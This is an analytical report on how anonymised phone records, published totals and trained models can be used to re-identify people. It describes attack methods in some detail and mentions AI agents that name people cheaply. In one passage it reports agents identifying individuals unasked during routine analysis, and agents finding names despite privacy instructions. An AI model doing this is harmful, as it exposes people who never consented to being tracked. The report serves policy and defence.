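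Five points from the operator's own records singled out more than 75% of subscribers. When the researchers used the Weibo locations instead, the best of seven published matching methods scored about 20%. The score gave partial credit when the right person ranked near the top of the list, so the share of exact matches may have been lower.

There were two main reasons for the gap:

- The two sets of records often disagreed. More than 37% of the Weibo locations were over two kilometres from the operator's record for the same hour. Apps reuse old GPS readings to save battery, and a phone may connect to a distant tower.
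- The outside information was thin. The app had reported only about four locations per person over the week.

The researchers then developed a method that tolerates errors in place and time. It scored 41% for people with more than ten app locations and 77% for those whose locations covered about ten different places.

Public check-ins were much less useful. Only 503 of the matched people had posted one during that week, and the average score with check-ins was very low. A company whose app is on many phones is therefore a more capable attacker than a stranger searching social media. The attack was also easier in this test than it would normally be, because everyone in the Weibo data was known to be in the operator's records.

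El Emam's point about samples applies to a single operator's records, where a unique match may be the wrong person if the target uses another network. In Rwanda in 2009, one operator dominated the market, so an attacker would have had little doubt about a match. In Congo, where Vodacom has only about a third of the market, a unique match would be much weaker evidence.

Home and work locations identify people more reliably than scattered sightings because they stay the same for months. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, a review, cites a study by Zang and colleagues in which attackers who knew people's home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from their two most used towers. Employers, colleagues and neighbours often know both addresses. The rural Togolese whose worries about phone metadata centred on people they knew were worried about those with the best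 outside information, although a jealous relative would still need access to the records.

Removing the codes that link a person's trips may not prevent re-identification. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, Ströbl and Kapp (2025) took GPS trips without user codes and regrouped them by person, using clues such as where people start their mornings and end their evenings. They found a significant risk of re-identification, though their two datasets covered only 74 and 182 people.

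### Recognising people by their contacts

*Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) shows that people can be recognised from their habits even if an operator removes locations and releases only who contacted whom, with new codes every few weeks to prevent long-term tracking. The study used 35 weeks of coded call and text records, without locations, for 43,606 subscribers of one operator.

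The attack has four steps:

1. For each subscriber and each week, a program calculates features of behaviour, such as the number of contacts, the number of calls and texts, and the share of contacts who account for most of them.
2. A neural network combines the subscriber's features with those of the subscriber's contacts, and learns which contacts deserve more weight. The output is a profile, a list of numbers that describes the subscriber's week.
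3. In training, the network sees two weeks from the same person and one from somebody else. It learns to make the profiles from the same person more alike.
4. The attacker calculates a profile for a known target from a different week and searches the coded records for the closest one.

The training step minimises

loss = max(0, d(same person) − d(different person) + λ)

where d is the distance between two profiles and λ is a safety margin. The loss is zero once the two weeks from the same person are closer together than the weeks from different people, by at least λ.

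The table shows how often the method found the right person among the 43,606, using records about the target from the week after the coded records ended. A random guess would be right about once in 43,606 attempts.

| What the attacker knows about the target | Right person ranked first | Right person in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own calls and texts | 15% | 35% |
| Also those of the target's contacts | 52% | 77% |
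| Also those of the contacts' contacts | 57% | 82% |

People's habits changed slowly. When the known week came 20 weeks after the coded records, the method still found 24% of people using their contacts' calls and texts, and 6% using only their own. With 16 weeks of information about the target instead of one, the share of people found rose from 52% to 66%. Success dropped in weeks with a national holiday, when people broke their routines. The easiest people to recognise were those who called and texted often and spread their calls and texts evenly among their contacts.

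The attacker must already have the coded records and at least a week of similar records about a person whose name they know. Someone with access to the target's phone could get the target's own calls and texts, but the success rate with those alone is 15%. The 52% rate also requires records of the calls and texts of everyone the target contacted, which normally only an operator or a government agency has. For example, the US government's phone surveillance could collect the records of a suspect's contacts as well as the suspect's own. According to Stanford News (2016), it had earlier extended to the records of those contacts' own contacts. An attacker might also have two sets of records released by the same operator and already know who one person is in one of them.

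The attack therefore matters most where operators rely on changing the codes. If an agency knows which code belonged to a subscriber in January, a new code in February will not reliably hide that subscriber. Under the European data-protection authorities' guidance on anonymisation, being able to link two records about the same person is a sign that the data are not anonymous. Creţu and colleagues conclude that records like these are personal data under the GDPR.

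Accuracy fell only slowly as the dataset grew, but the researchers could not test with more than 43,606 people, and a national operator may have millions of subscribers. Shared phones and second SIM cards, both common in poorer countries, would probably make people harder to recognise.

However, attack methods improve. A 2014 method found the right person 0.3% of the time in the same data. Records that looked safe against that method were not safe eight years later, and an operator cannot recall records it has released.

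### Finding out who owns a phone number

Police and security agencies often receive real phone numbers, not codes, and must find out who owns them. Stanford researchers Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell tested how hard this is in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016). According to Sophos' *Basic phone logs can reveal intimate details, study finds* (2016), 823 volunteers installed an Android app that collected their metadata. Volunteers needed a Facebook account, which the researchers used to check their results.

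The researchers identified 82% of the phone numbers, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata*. They ran automated searches on Yelp, Google Places and Facebook, then looked up the rest by hand with Google and a commercial database called Intelius. An earlier stage of the project, described in Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2014), used only the Yelp and Google Places directories and identified 6,107 of the 33,688 numbers that participants had contacted, or 18%. Much of the difference probably came from the hand searches, which are the slow and expensive part. A later section considers what happens when AI agents do this work.

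Someone who knows who owns the numbers a person calls can learn a great deal about that person. One participant had a long call from the cardiology group at a medical centre, calls with a laboratory and a pharmacy, and calls to a reporting line for a heart monitor. Another had a long early-morning call with her sister, called a Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks. The researchers concluded that she was pregnant. They also worked out the current city of 57% of participants, partly by identifying the businesses those participants had called.

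The study is weaker evidence about subscribers in poorer countries. Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers calling their data "small and unrepresentative", and all the directories they used are American. Many businesses in a poor country do not appear in any online directory, so a private investigator there might identify far fewer numbers. A government that requires identification to buy a SIM card can avoid this problem by looking up the owner in the register.

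Replacing phone numbers with codes protects against these searches, since nobody can look up a code such as C902 in a directory. This works only if the operator codes the numbers its subscribers call as well as their own.

### Recovering a hidden city and its dates

Some publishers hide the place and dates as well as the names. A Japanese dataset of GPS traces from 100,000 people, released for research, gives each location as a square on an unlabelled grid and each date as a day number from 0 to 74. In *Breaking Anonymity at Scale*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) used public information to recover the place and dates.

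To find the city, the researchers counted how many records fell in each part of the grid and compared the pattern with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. The publisher might have rotated or mirrored the grid, so they tried eight versions of it. Nagoya matched best. They then moved the grid over the map in small steps until the match stopped improving, which gave the real position of every square. Other researchers had already linked the data to Nagoya but had not published exact coordinates.

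To find the dates, the researchers looked at activity in residential areas. Most weeks had five working days followed by two days off, which showed that day 0 was a Sunday. Five other days also looked like days off, including a Tuesday. They compared this pattern with Japan's public holidays from 2015 to 2024, and only a starting date of 15 September 2019 fitted. Known events supported this date, as activity fell sharply on the day Typhoon Hagibis struck and rose at a Nagoya exhibition centre on the days of six public events.

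The researchers did not go on to identify anyone in the data, for ethical reasons. Recovering where and when the traces were recorded still removed the main obstacle to doing so, because an attacker needs that information to compare a trace with a known address or sighting. Of the 100,000 people, 67,342 had a combination of home and work squares that nobody else in the dataset shared.

The Japanese data were GPS traces from phones, not operator records, but the method relies on the shape of a city and the timing of its holidays, which operator records also reveal. An operator that replaced tower numbers with codes and left out the coordinates would hide more than the Japanese publisher did. Trips between towers would still show which towers are near each other, though, and an attacker might be able to work out the map from that.

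### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of these attacks were experiments. In several, the researchers took the outside information from the records themselves, and in Shanghai they worked with an operator that already had the correct matches. None of the studies documents a case in which someone obtained coded operator records in a weakly regulated country and used them to name people.

The closest example is an analysis of data from the D4D challenge, in which the operator Orange gave researchers coded phone records from Côte d'Ivoire. In one set of records, the codes changed every two weeks. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* notes that two computer scientists, Sharad and Danezis, found the anonymisation inadequate. They tested a real release from a low-income country, although they were looking for weaknesses in the anonymisation rather than trying to identify people.

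People have also been identified from other kinds of supposedly anonymous data. The same paper recounts that researchers recovered the taxi identifiers in a New York dataset, and that celebrities' trips could then be followed using paparazzi photographs that showed those identifiers. Ströbl and Kapp describe how researchers used a little public information to identify several people in public transport smart card data and recover their journeys over several years. In both cases, the outside information was easy to find.

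A lack of documented cases in weakly regulated countries would be poor evidence that people there are not being identified from their phone records. Attackers who have a copy of the records can do the matching on their own computers, where the operator cannot see it, and the people they identify are unlikely to find out. A country without a working regulator may also have nobody to investigate complaints or require operators to report leaks.

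Many of those most interested in phone records do not need to re-identify anyone. A police force that asks an operator for a subscriber's current location already knows whose phone it wants. An agency with direct access to a network can look up any number, and so can an operator's employee who has the key to the codes. Re-identification is mainly a risk from people who have the records but not this kind of access, such as a contractor, a researcher, a company that buys the records, or a thief who steals them from any of these.

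To train a wealth model, some projects also create a file that matches survey respondents' phone numbers to their codes. Anyone who obtains both this file and the coded records can name every respondent without any of the methods described here, and can see the codes of everyone those respondents called. A funder or ethics board that approves such a survey can ask who will hold the file and when they will destroy it.

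## What leaks from published totals and trained models

Instead of handing over coded records, an operator can release totals, or let an analyst train a model on its servers and take away only the model. Neither contains a row for each subscriber, but both are derived from such rows, and researchers have recovered facts about individuals from each.

### Rebuilding paths from tower counts

One common total is the number of phones at each tower in each time slot. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (Xu, Tu and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators in China share such counts in real time with car and property companies, and tests whether someone with only the counts could rebuild each person's path. The researchers used a week of one operator's records for 100,000 subscribers in a large Chinese city, and two weeks of data from a phone app for 15,500 people. They assigned each person to one tower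 in every half-hour slot, counted the people at each tower, and kept the real paths to check the results.

From the counts, an attacker knows where people were in each slot but not who was where. The attacker must therefore pair each position in one slot with the same person's position in the next. Suppose the counts at 02:00 show two phones at tower 118 and one at tower 163, and the counts at 02:30 show one phone each at towers 118, 163 and 204. One person may have gone from 118 to 204, a distance of 3 km, or one may have gone from 118 to 163 and another from 163 to 204, each a distance of 2 km. The attacker chooses the single 3 km trip because it involves less total travel. With thousands of people there are too many combinations to check one by one, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the pairing with the shortest total distance.

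The attack defines cost differently for each part of the day:

1. **Night.** Between midnight and six, the cost is the distance from the person's last tower, because most people are asleep. In the operator's data, 62% of subscribers used only one base station all night.
2. **Day.** The attack assumes that people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed, so the predicted position is the current one plus the last movement. The cost is the distance from that prediction, which was within a kilometre of the truth 74% of the time.
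3. **From one day to the next.** The attack links the days that look most alike, using the share of time spent at each tower.

The measure of likeness in the last step is

G = H(both days together) − ½ [H(day 1) + H(day 2)]

where H is entropy, which is higher the more evenly a person's time is spread over many towers. If A41F spends half of each day at tower 118 and half at tower 204, both days have an entropy of 1 bit, so do the two together, and G is 0. If the second day belongs to someone who divides it between two other towers, the combined entropy is 2 bits and G is 1. The attack prefers links with a low G.

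The reconstruction placed people at the right tower 73% of the time in the operator's data and 91% of the time in the app's. The rebuilt paths carry no names, but in 95% of cases a path's two most-used towers, usually near home and work, were enough to single it out. An attacker who knows both addresses could then name the person, as with coded records.

Coarser totals did not always protect privacy better. When the researchers replaced towers with districts of about 100 base stations, accuracy rose to 89% because there were fewer places to choose from. But the share of paths identifiable from two places fell from 95% to 62%, and each path revealed less about where the person had been. Lengthening the time slots from 30 minutes to three hours raised accuracy to 82% and left the paths as distinctive as before.

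Individuals were harder to pick out in larger groups, with accuracy falling from about 99% for 1,000 people to about 50% for 100,000. The 50% figure is hard to reconcile with the 73% in the study's main results, which also cover 100,000 people.

#### How far the result carries over

D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack and ran it on public data, because nobody outside the original team could check the Chinese figures. Their largest group was 197 taxis in Porto, and the others were 37 to 43 people in Beijing. The original method got at most 41% of positions right. An improved version that also used people's movements on earlier days reached 54% in Beijing and 32% in Porto. The researchers called the original results "over-exaggerated", but confirmed that the counts leak information about individuals. Their data were a poor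 substitute for phone records, because the researchers had to shift and join scattered GPS traces to get a continuous week.

They also stated that the attack needs counts that cover exactly the same people in every slot. Counts made from CDRs do not meet this condition, because a phone that makes no call or text during a slot is missing from every tower's total. Xu and colleagues met it by filling the gaps with points on a straight line between known positions. Their subscribers averaged 261 records in a week of 336 slots, so at least a fifth of the positions were filled. The attack's daytime step also assumes that people move in a straight line, so the filling probably raised its score.

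The 73% therefore overstates the risk from hourly CDR counts. Counts from signalling data, which include idle phones, are much closer to what the attack needs. A monthly table of trips between districts gives an attacker far less information, but neither study tested one.

### Finding out whether someone is in a total

Membership inference is an attack that tests only whether a known person's records went into a total. A match reveals something about that person when the total covers people who have something in common, but not when it covers every subscriber. Flowminder's Ebola analysis, for instance, followed subscribers whose phones had appeared in the affected health zones, so anyone in that group had probably been there.

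Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, ran the first such test on location totals. They had no phone records, so they used records from the 10,000 busiest London travel cards over four weeks in 2010 and from 534 San Francisco taxis. For each target, they drew many random groups of people, half of which included the target, and calculated hourly totals at each place. They trained a model to tell whether a group's totals included the target, then tested it on new totals. They scored it by AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

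The results depended on group size and on what the attacker already knew. The table compares them with those of a later test on real call records, described below.

| Study | What the attacker knows | AUC, 100 people | AUC, 1,000 people | AUC, largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | Travel of 1,100 passengers, including the target | 0.83 | near 0.5 | 1,000 was the largest |
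| Pyrgelis and colleagues | Past totals for other groups, and whether the target was in them | 0.78 | near 0.5 | slightly above 0.5 (9,500 people) |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | Past totals for the same groups, and whether the target was in them | over 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 (9,500 people) |
| Guan and colleagues | The target's own records | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.98 (3,000 people) |

Commuters were easier to detect because their travel was regular. When the groups stayed the same from week to week, detection using eight hours of totals from a Monday had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for the same hours on a Saturday. Taxis, whose routes depend on their passengers, were much harder to detect.

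The London results suggest that a total over 1,000 people is fairly safe unless the attacker has watched the same group before. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Guépin and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. The study, done with Flowminder, used call records from about 11,000 people in a Latin American city during June 2021. Its attacker has no records except the target's. The attacker uses the published totals to estimate how busy each tower and hour is, invents 5,000 people who fit that pattern, and builds practice totals from them. The practice totals come in pairs that differ in only one person, the target, which makes the target's effect easier to learn.

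Much of the attack's success comes from empty cells. The table had about 500 towers and 720 hours, or 360,000 cells, and covered only 1,000 people. If A41F made a call through tower 118 between five and six on a certain morning and the total for that cell is zero, A41F is not in the group. An attacker who knows many of A41F's calls can repeat this check for each one.

Deleting small counts, the usual precaution, worked only when it removed nearly all of the data. When the researchers deleted every count of one, the AUC was still about 0.98. When they deleted every count of five or fewer, it fell below 0.55, but 99% of the non-zero counts were gone. The common minimum of 15 subscribers would have left almost nothing in this table. A minimum count is more useful when larger areas, longer periods or bigger groups put most cells well above it.

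The attacker does not need the target's full history. With a random tenth of the target's records, the AUC was still 0.84, even after the researchers added a little random noise to the totals and deleted any counts of one. Knowing which places the target visited, but not when, was much less useful. A neighbour who knows someone's home and workplace is therefore a weaker attacker than someone who has seen part of the phone's call log and knows where its owner was during those calls.

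Enough noise can defeat the attack, and a later section explains how much is needed. Tests of noisy totals may overstate how well the noise protects people. Liu, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks*, found that the kind of neural network used in earlier tests had learned only a simple rule, and that a better rule identified members more often in the same data.

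### What a trained model retains

Memorisation means that a trained model retains details of particular people in its training data. The usual way to measure it comes from *The Secret Sharer* (2018), whose researchers tried it on, among others, the Google model that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. They plant an invented secret, such as a random number, in the training data. After training, they rank every number the secret could have been by how likely the model rates it. The secret's exposure is

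exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With 1,024 candidates, a true secret ranked first has an exposure of 10 − 0 = 10 bits, and one ranked fourth has 8 bits. A model that had retained nothing would rank the secret at random, on average near the middle of the list, where the exposure is 1 bit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that the maximum depends on the number of candidates, so two scores are comparable only if the lists are the same length.

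#### The 2026 audit of movement models

Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, audited models that predict where a person will go next. Cities use such models to plan transport and companies use them to anticipate demand. The researchers argue that the standard test misleads for movement data, for three reasons:

- A planted secret has nothing to do with the model's task, so any sign of it is evidence of memorisation. In movement data, the private facts are the ones the model is supposed to learn from, such as a daily trip from home to work.
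- A random list of towers makes a poor comparison. Nobody travels like that, so a model would rate almost any real path as more likely, whether or not it had memorised it.
- One score for a whole model does not show whose movements it has retained, and every path in the data belongs to somebody.

The researchers instead ranked each path in the training data against real paths the model had not seen. To test whether a model had memorised places, for example, they chose comparison paths with a similar shape but in other parts of the city. Some people had only 100 comparison paths and others more than 140,000, so ranking first scored 6.6 bits for some and 17 for others. They therefore also divided each path's rank by the number of comparisons. If a model has retained nothing, about 10% of the training paths should fall in the top tenth.

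Two of the three datasets came from mobile networks in Chinese cities. The third was the set of Japanese GPS traces that an app collected with users' consent and that Mishra and colleagues identified as coming from Nagoya. The table gives the results for a simple neural network.

| Dataset | Source | People | Paths in the top tenth | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Network records of calls and texts | 78,591 | 67% | 4.2 bits |
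| Shanghai | Network records of mobile data use | 6,132 | 22% | 1.8 bits |
| Japan | App, GPS | 99,610 | 89% | 5.6 bits |
| Expected with no memorisation | – | – | 10% | 1 bit |

Kouam and colleagues report in their introduction that up to 85% of paths were strongly memorised in some settings. Figures that high come from the app data. In the operator data, memorisation ranged from strong in Shenzhen to modest in Shanghai. Memorisation may not explain all of the Japanese result. The model trained on 2,000 paths, and the map had 30,785 squares, so many comparison paths probably crossed squares that the model had rarely or never seen, which would make them look unlikely.

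All three results call for caution because the training set was small. An operator could train on millions of paths, and each person's records might then affect the model less. The researchers also filled gaps in the records with each person's likely home at night and likely workplace during the day, which makes people's movements look more regular than they are.

In Shenzhen, the model memorised most about people who kept returning to the same few places, and least about those who often went somewhere new. In raw records the order is reversed, and people who travel widely are the most exposed.

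Choosing a small or simple model did not prevent memorisation. One of the seven models was a table of how often each tower follows each pair of towers, and it memorised paths too. If only one person in the training data went from tower 118 to 204 then to 163, that line of the table is a record of that person's trip. The neural network with the fewest internal values had the highest average exposure of all.

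#### Getting the paths back out

Memorisation harms someone only if an attacker can extract what the model retained. *Secrets Everywhere* includes two tests of this, both using only the model's predictions. In one, the attacker knows where a person was for the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day path and asks the model for the most likely continuations. In the other, the attacker knows the person's home and looks for the workplace. Both tests measure how far down the model's list the right answer appears.

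In Shanghai, the more strongly the model had memorised a path, the sooner the right answer appeared. The link was weaker in Shenzhen and Japan, and in some cases it almost disappeared for workplaces. These tests show which people are easier targets, but not how many an attacker could trace in practice. The earlier *Where have you been?* (2023) describes similar attacks on models that recommend places to visit, including one to find a user's most frequent location. An operator that keeps the model on its own servers and only answers questions can still be attacked this way.

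### Why wealth models are different

A model that estimates wealth probably retains much less about individuals than one that predicts movement. A movement model learns from whole paths to predict the next place on a path, while a wealth model takes a summary of someone's phone use and returns one number. The Rwandan model described earlier kept 101 features, so it amounts to about 101 weights, each of which reflects the answers of 856 people together. Nobody could read one respondent's calls, or probably even one respondent's possessions, from those weights. However, none of the audits above covers a wealth model, and some types would retain more. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, scores people by finding similar respondents, so it has to keep the respondents' data.

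The larger risk is that anyone who has a wealth model and can calculate the same features can score every subscriber on the network, including people who joined after the survey. Togo's model was trained on a few thousand interviews and scored millions of phone numbers. An outsider would need both the model and the phone records, but an operator already has the records.

Reusing a trained wealth model weakens one of the few existing checks, the local survey needed to build a new one. Running the old model again requires no survey and only the operator's permission. Models become less accurate over time, but a loss of accuracy like the one in Haiti might make a model too weak for an aid programme while leaving it useful to a company targeting advertisements.

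Agreements about phone data usually set terms for the records, such as who may see them and when the analyst must delete them. Deleting the records does not delete a model trained on them. A movement model may still contain parts of people's paths, and a wealth model can still score people. The agreement therefore also needs to specify who may keep a copy of the model, whom they may score with it, for what purpose and until when. For movement models, Kouam and colleagues want a memorisation audit to be mandatory before anyone uses the model.

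Keeping control of a wealth model conflicts with openness. Publishing the weights would let applicants and journalists see why the model rates some people as poor and help them challenge it. It would also let every organisation that already holds the phone records run the model.

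## What more capable AI changes

Most of the attacks in the last two sections needed specialists to design them, write the code and check the results. More capable AI could do much of that work cheaply. It could also infer more about each subscriber than older statistical models can, and operators could train large models on the data they already hold. The evidence that AI makes it cheaper to identify people in phone records is much stronger than the evidence that it makes better inferences about them.

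### Naming people from GPS traces

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps itself, such as searching the web and checking what it finds. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested whether agents could name people from location data that contained no names.

Because naming strangers would have caused the harm they were studying, the researchers recruited 43 people in Switzerland who consented to the use of their home and work addresses. For each person, they simulated three weeks of GPS points around the real home and workplace, with random error, gaps and short stops at invented places. To make the points realistic, they examined a commercial data broker's dataset but did not try to name anyone in it. The AI agents received only the simulated points and could read only public sources.

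The researchers describe the process only in outline, and they withheld the code, prompts and simulated data to avoid helping attackers. The agents first found where the phone was at night and during working hours. They converted these locations into street addresses and checked the Swiss federal register of buildings to see how many households shared the home address. They then searched directories, company websites and social media for someone connected with both places, and looked for a second source to confirm the match. The process stopped whenever the evidence was too weak, so a search could end before reaching any names if the home was in a large apartment block.

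The agents offered 19 names, and 18 were right, so they identified 42% of the 43 participants. The researchers had also searched by hand and concluded that public information was enough to name only 25 participants, so the agents identified 72% of those who could be named. In two of the seven cases they missed, the agents had found the right name but rejected it for lack of evidence. In another two, they identified the right household, and so at least the surname.

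Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 in AI model fees and took 17 minutes. Including failed attempts, each correct name cost 43 × $2.24 / 18, or about $5.35. The table scales the results up to 100,000 people.

| | 43 participants | 100,000 people at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $96 | $224,000 |
| Computing time | 12 hours | 28,000 hours |
| Correct names | 18 | about 42,000 |
| Wrong names | 1 | about 2,300 |

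An attacker who ran 100 searches at once would finish in about 12 days. With only 43 participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 57%, so a correct name could cost between $4 and $8. The researchers also point out that directory websites limit automated access, and a test of 43 people is too small to show how much that would slow a large attack.

Few attackers would want 100,000 names. Someone who wanted to know who had attended a political rally could pick out the 200 phones recorded there and identify about 84 of their owners for about $450, if the traces were as precise as those in the Swiss test.

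Not all of this ability comes from AI. Thees and colleagues compare their result with a 2007 study by Krumm, which used real GPS traces from 172 drivers and a free online directory to name about 5% of them. Krumm's data were messier, and 43% of the drivers' addresses had no listing in the directory. Thees and colleagues placed their simulated points around the correct address, and 19 of their 43 participants appeared in a public residential register. They did not compare the agents with a human investigator or conventional software, so their study shows that the attack is cheap but not how much cheaper AI made it.

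### From GPS to phone towers

The Swiss method depends on precise locations. The agents narrowed each home down to a cell of about 11 by 8 metres, roughly the size of a house. A tower that serves one square kilometre covers an area about 12,000 times larger, and 10,000 people might live there in a dense city. If their jobs were spread evenly over 100 other towers, about 100 people would share each combination of home and work towers. Real commutes are uneven, so some combinations belong to only one person. But an agent could name that person only with a source that lists where people live and work.

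Such sources are scarce in many low-income countries. Thees and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have to rely on less precise data without a national building register. They also found that people with a larger public presence were easier to name. Of the 43 participants, 33 were named on a company website, whereas few farmers in rural Togo are.

If a country's SIM register leaked, anyone holding phone records with the real numbers could look up the owners without AI. For records that use codes instead of numbers, the register would help only if it included addresses, and even then it would list thousands of people near each tower.

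A voter roll could be more useful because it may contain other details, such as the occupations listed in Togo's. Suppose a coded phone is near a rural clinic during working hours and near a certain village at night, and the roll for that village lists one nurse. An agent could link the phone to the nurse, and could try the same for every village in the country. The Swiss team did not test anything like this, but each step is simpler than those its agents completed.

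People in tower data are easier to identify when the attacker starts with a name and looks for the matching records. Four known places and times are enough to single out most people in a large set of coded records. An AI agent could collect such points about a chosen person from dated photographs, event programmes and news reports, and a location accurate to a kilometre is good enough. The attack works only if the target has left public traces, and in the Shanghai matching experiment fewer than 1% of the app users had posted a public check-in during the week of the study. Journalists, politicians and activists are therefore more at risk from this attack than most subscribers.

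### Names from other weak clues

Other experiments in 2026 found that agents make it cheap to identify people, although they used text and film ratings instead of phone records. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched six of 24 published interviews, in which unnamed scientists mentioned their own publications, to specific works. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Lermen and Carlini (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe an agent that identified users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles with few mistakes. They estimate that the same work would take a human investigator hours.

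The largest of these tests, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), generated 822 interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. It removed names and other direct identifiers from the interviews, then tried 15 combinations of model and settings. The best five named 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's checks. Everyone in the test had a public web page, so the success rate would be lower for a random group of people.

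An attacker also needs to know which names are likely to be correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names an agent had marked as high-confidence, the share that were correct rose from 18–45% to 89–97% in six of the set-ups. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) contains the experiment closest to phone records, because it matches people by tabular records of their behaviour. The researchers gave an agent a few of one Netflix user's film ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates, and the agent had to find that user's record among those of 1,000 users. The table shows how often it succeeded, compared with a specialised method from 2008.

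| Ratings known | 2008 method | Agent using GPT-5 | Agent using Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56–60% | 79% | 53% |
| 4 | 91–92% | 95% | 97% |
| 8 | 98–99% | 99% | 97% |

AI substantially improved the matching only when there were very few clues, and only with one of the two models. With eight ratings, there was almost no room for improvement. More importantly, the agents worked from general instructions in plain English, while the 2008 method needed an expert to choose its settings. Anyone who obtains coded phone records and a few facts about a person can now ask an agent for a match in the same way.

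Agents may also identify people without being asked. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave agents a routine analysis task and two datasets that happened to overlap. An agent using Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An operator could face this problem if it let agents analyse coded records with access to a customer file or the open web.

Telling an AI agent to protect privacy reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In Wen and Li's test on a sample of interviews, such an instruction cut the agent's average success rate at identifying people from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it while searching, so anyone with access to its search logs could read it.

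#### Looking up phone numbers

Agents could also take over the slow manual searches that the Stanford researchers needed to find the owners of most of their phone numbers. At Li's price of up to $0.50 per search, an agent could look up one person's 100 contacts for at most $50, or all 33,688 numbers from an early stage of the Stanford project for about $17,000.

That estimate covers the cost but not the success rate, because none of these experiments tested agents on phone numbers. Missing directories and coded numbers would stop an agent just as they stop a person.

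### Guessing what people are like

Research on how much language models can infer about people grew quickly after *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could guess personal attributes from text. Thees and colleagues report that the models could infer location, income and sex with up to 85% accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times as fast.

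*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally guessed people's attributes more accurately than smaller ones from the same family. However, Google's Gemma-4-12B did better than Alibaba's larger Qwen3-14B.

These results do not carry over easily to phone metadata, which contain no text. People who write online mention their jobs, their children and how much rent they pay, whereas CDRs give a language model much less to infer from.

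In *HiCoTraj*, Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can infer people's age, income and education from their movements alone. They turned the movements of 6,000 simulated people into written diaries of the places each visited, then asked two small models to guess these attributes without showing them any examples with the correct answers.

| Attribute | Number of categories | Right by random guessing | Right, better of the two models |
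|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 25% | 44% |
| Income | 6 | 17% | 29% |
| Education | 5 | 20% | 25% |

Even these modest scores overstate how well the method works. The diaries included the names of shops and workplaces, which tower data lack, and the models did badly on the less common categories. Larger models might do better.

The experiment matters because it needed no training labels. Wealth models need a local survey to supply those labels, and in a country without a working regulator, that survey is one of the few points at which an ethics board or a funder can set conditions. If a language model could estimate wealth from phone records without a survey, that check would disappear. Income guesses that are right 29% of the time are far too inaccurate to replace a survey, but progress on this task is worth monitoring.

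Larger models do not remove the difficulty of inferring personal traits from location data. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) used a week of smartphone location data from 5,000 Shenzhen residents, linked to their age, gender, occupation and income. Income was partly predictable from movement, with an AUC of 0.71, but the AUC for gender, age and type of job was only 0.55 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

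*On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (Uğurel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used richer data, from travel surveys around Seattle in which people reported the purpose of each trip and how they travelled. It improved on earlier predictions of age, gender and income by measuring how people combined their trips, but it still describes the links between travel and such traits as often "weak, noisy, and highly context dependent".

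*Pretrained Mobility Transformer* (2024) describes a model trained only on the movements of people in the United States. The numbers it used to represent each small area were enough to predict that area's income and education levels with moderate accuracy. A mobile operator that trained a similar model might therefore produce a rough map of wealth without intending to.

### Models trained on operators' data

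A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains once on a lot of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Several teams have tried to build one for human behaviour. *GTS-LUM* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that a team at the network equipment maker Huawei trained on three months of call, data and service logs from 193,799 telecom customers. It predicts which internet service a customer will use next, for marketing. *BehaveGPT* (Gong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model, trained on logs collected by the handset maker Honor, that predicts what a phone's owner will do next.

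Neither team compared its model with a simple rule, such as predicting that people will do what they usually do. Jaskari, Roy and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison in *Temporal social network modeling of mobile connectivity data with graph neural networks*. They tested four neural networks on three years of CDRs from 247,732 people in a European country. The networks predicted how many calls and texts each pair of people would exchange in the next month. The simple rule was to predict the average of the previous four months.

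*Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (Polas, 2026) compares tabular foundation models with carefully tuned decision-tree models, the usual tool for predicting which customers will leave an operator. Tabular foundation models learn from large numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table with some of the answers filled in, they predict the rest without further training.

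| Study | What the models predict | Foundation model or neural network | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | The next service a customer uses | Right answer among five guesses 4.9% of the time | 2.1–3.9%, other large models |
| Gong and colleagues | A phone owner's next action | Over 10% better recall | Other trained models |
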